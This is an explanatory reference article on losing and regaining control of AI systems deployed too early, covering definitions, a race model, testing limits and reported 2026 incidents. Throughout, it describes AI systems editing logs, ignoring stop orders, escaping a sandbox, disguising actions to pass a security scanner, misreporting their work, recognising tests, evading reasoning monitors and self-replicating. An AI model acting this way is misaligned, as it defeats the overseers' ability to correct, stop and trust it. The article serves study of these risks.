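# Loss of control after an AGI system is deployed too early, and the conditions for regaining oversight

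## What does it mean to lose control of an AI system and to regain it?

In AI safety, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. It can begin with a system being released too early. In a hypothetical case, a company trains a system that does most office and research work as well as the company's own staff. Rivals are close behind, so the company cuts its testing from three months to two weeks and deploys the system. For some weeks the system does what its users ask, and managers widen its access to code, cloud accounts and payments. Then an engineer finds that it has been renting computers nobody asked for and editing the logs that recorded the rentals. She orders it to stop. It returns a confirmation but continues through a second account. Her colleagues revoke its passwords and shut down the servers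 they know about, but they see the activity continue from machines the company does not own. In 2026, developers did lose and regain control of real agents, though these were far less capable and control was lost in a weaker sense of the phrase.

### Basic terms

The system in the example is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work. Definitions vary mostly in how much work they include and how skilled the humans have to be. The example does not depend on the system being a superintelligence, which would be far more capable than all humans.

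Deployment means putting a system to real work. It can be internal, where the developer's staff use the system to write code or run experiments, or external, where customers and the public use it. Outsiders can examine only what a company releases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review published by an international group of experts in February 2026, leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer to the public. A dangerous system could therefore be in use before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

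An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take a series of actions by itself. When a model only answers questions, a person still has to act on the answer, whereas an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has read it. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so shutting down one company's servers does not stop a copy elsewhere.

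Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend. A system can be misaligned without being conscious or malicious. The Safety Report, for instance, treats deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, whatever goes on inside the system. Weeks of good behaviour do not rule out misalignment, because models now regularly identify test prompts as tests and may behave differently when they are not being tested.

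Oversight is the ability of accountable people to see what a system does and to direct, correct or stop it in time. The engineer in the example lost part of this ability when the system began editing its logs, well before she gave an order that had no effect.

### Where the idea comes from

People worried about losing control of machines before any machine was capable enough to pose that risk. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said he expected machines to take control at some stage and cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), to which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) also traces the concern. In a radio talk that year, Turing considered keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that people might react too slowly to control a fast machine effectively. In 1965 the statistician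 I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The opening example follows a pattern that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the "treacherous turn". A system with the wrong aims has reason to cooperate while it is weak, because cooperation keeps it running, but loses that reason once it is too strong to stop.

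### How much has to go wrong

Under the Safety Report's definition, control of AI systems is lost when nobody controls them any longer and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". If thieves steal a model's weights and run it for their own ends, the first condition is not met, because the thieves control it. If a developer cannot stop an agent but its cloud provider can by closing an account, regaining control is too easy to meet the second condition.

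In the report's 2025 edition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), the second part of the definition was "no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps that wording. The newer wording has a practical advantage because it covers cases where the path is clear but ruinous, such as switching off a country's data centres. Gruetzemacher bases a scheme of emergency planning on the distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery. A government needs a plan for carrying out an extremely costly recovery, but if recovery is impossible, no response plan helps and all useful effort has to come beforehand. He notes that recovery could be impossible without human extinction, since people might survive indefinitely in a world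 whose course they no longer set.

The Safety Report analyzes only active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to constrain them. Passive loss of control happens when people hand so many decisions to AI systems that nobody exercises meaningful control any more. Active loss of control would require a system with the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026, the report judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to enable loss of control.

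Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that existing definitions of loss of control differed too much to guide action. Some covered failures that already occur, while others covered only superintelligence. For Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and plotted them by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people are affected and how badly they are harmed. Persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. They used the resulting plot to define three degrees of loss of control.

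| Degree | Harm | Containment | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Relatively easy | Below the economic damage that marks a national-level event in the US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost | Potentially a significant effect on US homeland security |
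| Strict loss of control | Maximal | None, the harm is permanent | Human extinction |

Stix and colleagues warn that none of these boundaries is exact. Bounded loss of control corresponds roughly to the Safety Report's "extremely costly" cases. The top degree fits less well because it excludes permanent disempowerment that humanity survives, which Stix and colleagues considered too uncertain to cover. The three degrees also hide cases where severity and persistence differ. If an agent has copied its weights to a dozen unknown machines and done nothing else, it has caused almost no harm, so the event is a Deviation by severity, though by persistence it may already be close to the top of the scale. That early, quiet stage matters a great deal to anyone who has to respond.

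A third definition leaves out both damage and cost. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. Under the brief's definition, as given in the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), people have lost control of an autonomous system when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An operator can apply such a test during an incident, before knowing how much recovery will cost.

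With a low threshold, "loss of control" covers a wide range of incidents. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the 2026 incidents as "significant loss of control events", Hindustan Times reported, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to 7 August. Almost none of the incidents in such a count would meet the Safety Report's definition. Stix and colleagues fear that using the term loosely makes people sceptical about the serious cases. But if only a catastrophe can meet the definition, people will learn that they have lost control too late to act. The UN panel distinguishes between levels of loss of control. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio holds that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment all came together in a real system in 2026, which goes further than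 the Safety Report did in February. Yet the panel does not predict severe loss of control, and it does not treat the halting of one incident as evidence that people could halt a more capable system. From here on, this report uses "loss of control" without a qualifier in the Safety Report's sense.

Whichever threshold one picks, it matters whose control is at stake. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that most writers define the loss without defining control. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in levels and belongs to a particular person or group, so a company can lose control of its agent while the country around it keeps its power grid and food supply running. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, if the disruption is bad enough. The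 definition is so wide that, as Chin and colleagues accept, loss of control has existed for a long time, which makes it a poor warning sign. But it does explain why a government might stop a rogue system and still be worse off. If the shutdown also disables hospitals, the government regains control over the AI but loses control over something people care about more.

### Three things that "regaining control" can mean

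In the most immediate sense, regaining control means stopping the system. Gruetzemacher calls this containment and directs it at whatever the system needs to operate, chiefly data centres, networks and electricity. A contained system may still exist, as long as it can't act freely.

Removing every copy is a separate task, which he calls threat neutralisation. It has to be finished before anyone lifts the containment, because a surviving copy could spread again once the networks are reconnected. An adversarial system might have left dormant copies on scattered devices, or might persuade someone to preserve one. Removal is harder the more entrenched a system is, meaning the more copies, resources or dependent users it has. Engineers can confirm that a given machine is clean, but they would need a complete list of the places a copy could be to confirm that none survives.

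Being able to trust and use AI again is a third achievement, which the other two do not guarantee. Gruetzemacher's plan ends with recovery, meaning repairing infrastructure and keeping government going. A society could do both and still have no AI system it dared to switch on. The developer in the opening example would have to find out why its system acted against instructions, train a new one, and show that the fault was gone, using the same kind of tests that missed it the first time. The Safety Report states that developers cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Until they can, staying safe may mean doing without the technology, which is harder the more work people have moved onto it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that control can become difficult long before shutdown becomes impossible. Once AI-run activity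 has spread across institutions, intervening takes coordinated action, independent alternatives, and a clear idea of which consequences a shutdown can still prevent.

### Response time and the correction window

This reference orders the whole question by one comparison, which is its own device and not an established formula of the field. The correction window is the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the point after which intervention no longer works. The response time is the time people need to detect the problem, decide what to do and carry it out, counted from the same first sign. Humans regain control if

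detection + decision + execution < correction window.

Suppose that the first odd entry appears in a log at hour 0. A reviewer notices it at hour 30, managers argue until hour 42, and engineers finish revoking the system's access at hour 48. If the system would have copied its weights to outside machines at hour 60, the company has regained control with 12 hours to spare. If the system copies them at hour 40, the same response fails because the managers are still arguing and no one has started revoking access. Most of the 48 hours pass before the reviewer notices the entry, so halving that delay would save fifteen hours, compared with three for halving the engineers' work.

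The end of the window separates the Safety Report's two cases, one where people can still regain control and one where they cannot. Before the window closes, regaining control usually requires greater sacrifices with each hour. However, each meaning of "regaining control" has its own window. For example, once the weights have reached machines that nobody can trace, it may be too late to remove every copy, even though people could still stop the system by cutting networks and power.

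Others have described parts of the comparison. Chin and colleagues analyse control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and list too little reaction time as one way control fails. Gruetzemacher adds a verification step between detection and response, and warns that some losses of control could run faster than human decision cycles. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an October 2026 opinion piece on military AI in Eurasia Review, includes time in its definition of control, under which accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorised actions "within the time the mission requires".

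The inequality simplifies the situations it describes. Execution is complete only when the intervention has worked. The Eurasia Review piece describes a hypothetical logistics system whose main interface acknowledges a stop order while a delegated agent keeps rerouting shipments. An operator who trusted the acknowledgement would wrongly conclude that the intervention was complete. A system that conceals what it does can also shorten the window without acting any faster, because the first detectable sign comes later while the point of no return stays where it was. In the worst case, no sign comes before that point and the window has zero length. Nobody can measure the window during the event, so managers who argue for twelve hours are weighing the known cost of a shutdown against a deadline they have to guess.

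The comparison also fits passive loss of control imperfectly, but for the opposite reason. The window may last for decades, and the signs may be easy to see. The decision can still come too late because no one has to make it at any particular moment.

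## Why would a developer deploy a system before it has been tested enough?

The company in the opening example cut its testing from three months to two weeks because rivals were close behind. Its managers may have known the danger and accepted it to be first. They may also have sincerely concluded from two weeks of clean results that the system was safe. Neither mistake requires unusual recklessness, and a company can make both at once.

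### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the competitive pressure. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds, whatever precautions the other teams took.

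A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins the race without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to µ, so a higher µ means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which rarely decides the race if µ is 10 but often does if µ is 1.

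A team that lowers its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know when they choose.

Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2. Team A happens to have a capability of 1.5 and team B a capability of 1.0.

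- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** Both choose complete safety. If A dropped to 0.9, it would expect to win about 55% of races instead of 50%, but a tenth of those wins would end in disaster, so its expected payoff would fall from 0.50 to 0.49. A wins and there is no disaster.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** The equilibrium choice is s = c/2, because a weak team expects to lose unless it cuts corners. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.5. A wins, with a 25% chance of disaster.
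- **Both teams know both capabilities.** If A chose a safety of 0.6, its score would be 0.9, and B could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1. B would do so, since a one-in-ten chance of success beats the payoff of 0 it gets if A succeeds. A therefore goes down to 0.5, where B could catch up only by dropping all precautions and making disaster certain. A wins, with a 50% chance of disaster.

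Team A has the same lead over the same rival in each case, and only the teams' knowledge changes. The chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities two teams might have, is 0 in the first case, 1/3 in the second and 5/12 in the third. The table gives these averages with some variations, all calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
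|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, less enmity between teams lowers the risk, while more teams and a smaller role for skill raise it. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know every team's skill can be safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust, and therefore agreements between teams, an effect the model leaves out.

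In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to agree on shared measures of AI progress, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In the race model, better knowledge of rivals' progress is dangerous on its own, because a leader that sees its lead is narrow has a reason to cut corners. Pachocki also called for developers to agree on improvements in monitoring before anyone crosses a threshold, and this agreement would remove the leader's reason to cut corners.

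The model leaves out a good deal. One commenter in the forum discussion *AI arms race* suggested that a system may need some safety to be useful at all, so precautions may do more than slow a team down. An agent that ignores instructions, for example, is a bad product. But this pressure applies only to faults that customers notice, so a fault that is rare, or that the system conceals, does the developer no harm until it appears.

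### Why clean test results can mislead

Teams in the race model know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real developers have to estimate it from tests, and even ideal tests miss rare failures. Suppose engineers run n independent trials that resemble real use and see no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean result would still have a 5% chance:

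(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Suppose the company in the opening example can run 500 full-length trials a week. Two weeks of testing would give it 1,000 trials and, if none fail, an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. Customers may start a million runs in the first month, and a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures. The full three months would have given 6,500 trials and a bound of about 460 failures per million runs. To bring the bound down to one failure per million, the company would need three million clean trials, which would take more than a century at that pace. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the trials can't establish that. How much this matters depends on whether a single failure is a nuisance or the start of something irreversible.

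The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in a trial as it would in real use. Suppose it fails in 1% of real runs, but recognises nine out of ten trials as tests and never fails in those. Only 100 of the 1,000 trials then show how it behaves in real use, and there is a 37% chance that none of them fails. If that happened, the engineers would report an upper bound of 0.3% on a failure rate that is actually 1%.

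Models seem to be recognising tests more often. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, released that September. The card, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports that the newer model is better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The two models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations, which Zvi takes as a sign of lost ground because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. The card does not establish that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it, but the same score is weaker evidence of safety when a model is more aware of tests. OpenAI's September guidelines recommended that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI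 plans to make training AI models safer* points out that those guidelines cover one stage of training and leave out deployment.

Short tests can also miss failures that occur in longer runs. If an agent has a 1% chance of going wrong in each hour of work, a one-hour test will catch the problem 1% of the time, while a 100-hour run will go wrong 63% of the time. The hourly chance may not stay constant either. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so a model could stop following an instruction not to do something late in a task, well after a short test would have ended.

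### OpenAI's paused long-horizon model

That finding comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. The company had given some of its staff access to an unreleased model that could work by itself for very long periods. The same model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, a result OpenAI announced in May. When staff used the model, it did things that the company's existing evaluations had not caught.

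In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. Its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, blocked this, so it spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the result. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, and the harm was trivial, but the company could not take the information back because other participants had already seen the method, which they later used in record-setting entries.

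In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised what it was doing and got through. It was open about this in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. Controls that judge one action at a time are poorly suited to such behaviour, because each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the sequence as a whole.

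OpenAI paused internal access. It turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model to retain its instructions, and added a monitor that follows each entire run and can halt it. Engineers then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is decent evidence that the company fixed the problems it had found, but much weaker evidence about new kinds of problems, because the replay tested the same sort of failures that the safeguards were designed around.

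OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can reveal every behaviour in advance, so developers should deploy in stages, watch closely and be ready to pull back. This is the best argument for deploying a system before testing has shown whether it is safe, because some of the evidence can only come from use. But the argument depends on the response time being shorter than the correction window, as it was with this model. A developer that learns about an AGI system's faults in the same way has to bet, before it knows what the first serious fault is, that it will have time to act.

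### Why internal use comes first

Developers use models inside the company before they release them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxes, practical work by employees, and release to others, with a safety review before each advance. This order is a sensible precaution because a company can watch its own staff more closely than its customers.

Competition also gives developers a reason to deploy a model internally before it has been tested enough. A model that writes code and runs experiments helps to build its successor, and the developer benefits as soon as its staff can use it. Keeping the model from researchers therefore delays the next one. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI raised the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold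 in six months, and that Anthropic's model Claude writes over 80% of that company's code. Internal use is also risky, because staff sometimes work with versions that lack the guardrails of released models, and a misaligned model could quietly spoil the experiments or code that go into its successor.

Few outsiders can see any of this. Transformer examined three American state laws on frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In July 2026 only California's was in effect. It requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but sets no minimum standard for managing them. The largest developers also send regular risk reports to a state office, where a single adviser reviews them. An earlier version of the bill would have made these reports public, but legislators dropped that requirement after companies objected. From 2028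 Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is adequate. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Transformer quotes Mackenzie Arnold's view that this would seemingly not have counted as a reportable incident under any of the three laws.

OpenAI's handling of its long-horizon model shows the effect of leaving disclosure to the company. OpenAI paused the model although no law required it to. However, Transformer calculates that the public learned of the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after OpenAI had celebrated the model's mathematical work without mentioning any misbehaviour.

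Outside assessors' access has since improved somewhat. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Such assessors can look at a system before its release, but this is a pilot at one developer, so it does little to reassure a rival that everyone else is being careful.

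### How developers acted under pressure in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is similar to the race model's prediction for teams that know each other's capabilities. In that model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a developer with no lead takes no precautions. Anthropic's policy also makes one important precaution, pausing, depend on the developer's lead, though it does not go nearly as far as the model.

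The company has slowed down at least once since then. It delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relays TechCrunch's coverage.

The clearest example of a developer holding back is OpenAI, which announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, and that the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*,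 Zvi cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Zvi thought the decision left Anthropic in a strong position, so OpenAI was giving up some competitive advantage by shelving the model.

It is less clear how much OpenAI gave up by shelving the model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the shelving as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The commenter on the race model had a point here, since customers would have noticed these faults. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the bar is particularly high for models released to users, which leaves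 open how high it is for models that only staff use. The episode is good evidence that a leading developer will act on a bad test result even in a close race. It is weaker evidence of what a developer will do when the tests find no problems and the only argument for waiting is that they were too short.

OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models that September, and later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. In the race model, too, both teams can be more careful without either falling behind only if they make an agreement.

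### The argument that waiting costs lives

A developer might also deploy early because it believes that delay does harm. Bostrom (2026) makes this argument most fully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die without a great advance in medicine, which superintelligence might provide. He answers the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds AGI by saying that one could equally hold that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Jack Clark (2026), who quotes this reply in *Import AI 445*, is a co-founder of Anthropic and so has a stake in the question.

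Some invented numbers illustrate the tradeoff between launching now and waiting. Suppose that 1% of people die each year and that superintelligence would end these deaths if it went well, but that launching it today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. One year of safety work would lower the risk to 17%, a second year to 15.5% and a third to 15%. A person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is then 80% today, 82.2% after one year, 82.8% after two and 82.5% after three. It is best to wait two years and then accept a 15.5% risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's much more detailed models lead to a similar conclusion, that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

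This does little to justify skipping tests. With the same numbers, another eleven weeks of testing in the opening example would have led to the deaths of about 0.2% of people, so it would have been worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than roughly 0.2 percentage points. According to Clark's summary of the paper, pausing or slowing down might make sense at the very end of development, when pre-deployment testing takes place.

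The argument counts only the interests of people who are alive now. If future generations count as well, extinction is a far greater loss and a long delay becomes easier to justify. In his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that the paper omits factors that matter for deciding which timing is best all things considered. A reply in the comments that appears to be his adds that he would not argue that counting only living people is the correct stance. Commenters objected that even people who think only of the living may want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end.

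In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. The argument counts the interests of people alive today, and Haggstrom, who is 58, regards the race as a threat to his chances of reaching 65. A developer that launches early takes the risk on behalf of people who may have refused it, whereas a surgeon needs the patient's consent. In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the position that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, which is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's conclusion.

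*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. It also concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because a technique that halves the risk of a launch may persuade a selfish actor to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back.

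## How does control slip away after deployment, and what makes the loss permanent?

In the opening example, the company could have stopped its system in the first week by ending a single process. By the time the engineer gave her order, the system had become more entrenched, though no more capable. Stopping it then required help from every firm whose computers it had rented, and the company did not know which firms those were.

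Researchers have no standard list of stages for this process. The table arranges the developments they describe most often, starting with those that leave people the most ways to intervene.

| Stage | What still stops the system | What no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted behaviour on the developer's own machines | Ending the run or revoking its access | A corrected instruction, if the system ignores it |
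| Copies or helper agents running there unnoticed | Shutting down every machine they could be on | Ending only the runs that appear in the records |
| Copies on outside machines | The owners of those machines, once someone has traced the copies | Anything the developer does alone |
| Income and computing power of its own | Banks, cloud companies and governments acting together | Removing copies one at a time |
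| Essential services that depend on it | A very costly shutdown, or a slow replacement of one service after another | A quick shutdown that people can afford |
| Influence over the training of its successors | Rebuilding from models and tools that predate the influence | Replacing the system with a newer one |

A system does not have to go through these stages in order. One that never leaves its developer's servers can still influence the training of its successor, and hospitals can come to depend on a system that has always followed instructions.

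### Rogue deployments inside the developer

The best evidence about unnoticed copies comes from the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust.

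Developers train models to be very aggressive about solving a problem, or about convincing people that they have solved it, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. An agent trained this way might take extra computing power only because it helps with the task, without any wish to escape.

According to the advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR thought that agents lacked the judgement and reliability to sustain a rogue deployment against a serious investigation. But investigators need a reason to start, and the agents' records may not give them one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the transcripts of OpenAI's agents stopped matching what the agents had done. It also says that developers often reserve their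 strongest monitors for riskier activities because of the cost, and do not disclose what share of internal agents' activity they monitor. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how long a small rogue deployment would go unnoticed.

The companies in METR's pilot could redact information and drop out without any announcement, so the published findings may make them look better than they are. The findings also describe the models of early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

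### The self-exfiltration window

A system self-exfiltrates when it copies its own weights out of its developer's control. Gruetzemacher uses the term "self-exfiltration window" for the short period after a highly capable system begins to operate independently. During this period, the system has not yet spread or set up spare infrastructure, so it still depends on computers and network connections that people can identify. If people cut these off in time, the system stops.

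Suppose that the system in the opening example starts its first outside copy at hour 60, on servers rented from one cloud company. At hour 62, one phone call to that company would end the escape. After the system starts a second copy with another company at hour 66, it would take two calls close together, because either copy could react to the loss of the other. By hour 90 the system has copies in a dozen countries, and nobody knows whom to call. The chance to end the escape has no sharp cutoff, but for practical purposes it is gone once the system can replace copies faster than people find them.

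The correction window may open before any weights leave, if there are signs of trouble by then. But it may also open so late that people have only the rest of the self-exfiltration window to intervene, as would happen if the first detectable sign were an unexplained bill at hour 75.

Gruetzemacher classifies hostile systems by how capable and how entrenched they are. The worst case is a highly capable, deeply entrenched system, because it prepares for countermeasures and may control money or physical assets. Less capable systems can also be hard to remove if they spread widely enough, and he gives the example of a swarm of replicating agents that are individually unsophisticated but keep adapting. A system that is neither capable nor entrenched is a nuisance, although it can still do significant harm.

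He does not estimate how long the window lasts. Its length depends largely on how quickly a system can set up a working copy elsewhere, which researchers have begun to measure.

### Can current models copy themselves?

METR uses "rogue replication" to mean AI systems acquiring and keeping the resources they need to operate independently of humans, while evading shutdown. When it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, METR judged this very unlikely for any system that OpenAI would develop in the next six months. That forecast assumed progress would stay on trend, and it has since expired. In METR's worst-case projection, OpenAI's best model in April 2026 would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Rogue replication would require more complex work and greater reliability, with police and fraud-prevention teams trying to find the system.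 METR also noted that agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs simplified self-replication tasks in controlled environments. Models' success rates on these tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, which covers UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. UK AISI still considered models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It had no evidence that models had spontaneously tried to replicate.

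RepliBench, a set of tests by UK AISI, covers separate parts of replication, such as obtaining computing power or installing a model on it, so a 60% success rate on these tasks does not mean that a model could replicate 60% of the time. If a system had to complete five parts in a row, with an independent 60% chance of completing each, it would replicate 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of the time. Retrying failed steps can raise this figure, and interruptions by defenders can lower it. UK AISI therefore claims only that a model unable to do all the parts probably cannot replicate, and that one able to do them all might still fail to replicate.

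*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, May 2026) reported a test of the whole sequence. The researchers instructed agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. The table gives the share of runs that ended with a working copy, excluding runs in which the agent refused the task.

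| Family | Oldest model | Middle model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Opus 4 (May 2025): 6% | Opus 4.5 (November 2025): 16% | Opus 4.6 (February 2026): 81% |
| GPT | GPT-5 (August 2025): 0% | GPT-5.1 (November 2025): 0% | GPT-5.4 (March 2026): 33% |

Opus 4, the older Claude model, gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies, because it usually failed to transfer the weights or start the copy. Most of the later improvement was therefore in ordinary engineering. Refusals greatly affected some models' results. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and its success rate was 15% if these count as failures.

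The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an openly available model. Qwen models copied themselves, and one small version succeeded in 33% of the runs it did not refuse. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave that version a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and successive copies did the same to machines in Finland and then India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human involvement.

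Conditions were easier than they would be in a real attack. The researchers told the agents which server to attack, and the servers had none of a company's usual defences. Each server also had the specialised processors that a large model needs, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable and vulnerable machines would probably be the main obstacle on the open internet. A frontier system trying to escape would also have to obtain or recreate its own weights, and might need much more hardware than the small Qwen model did.

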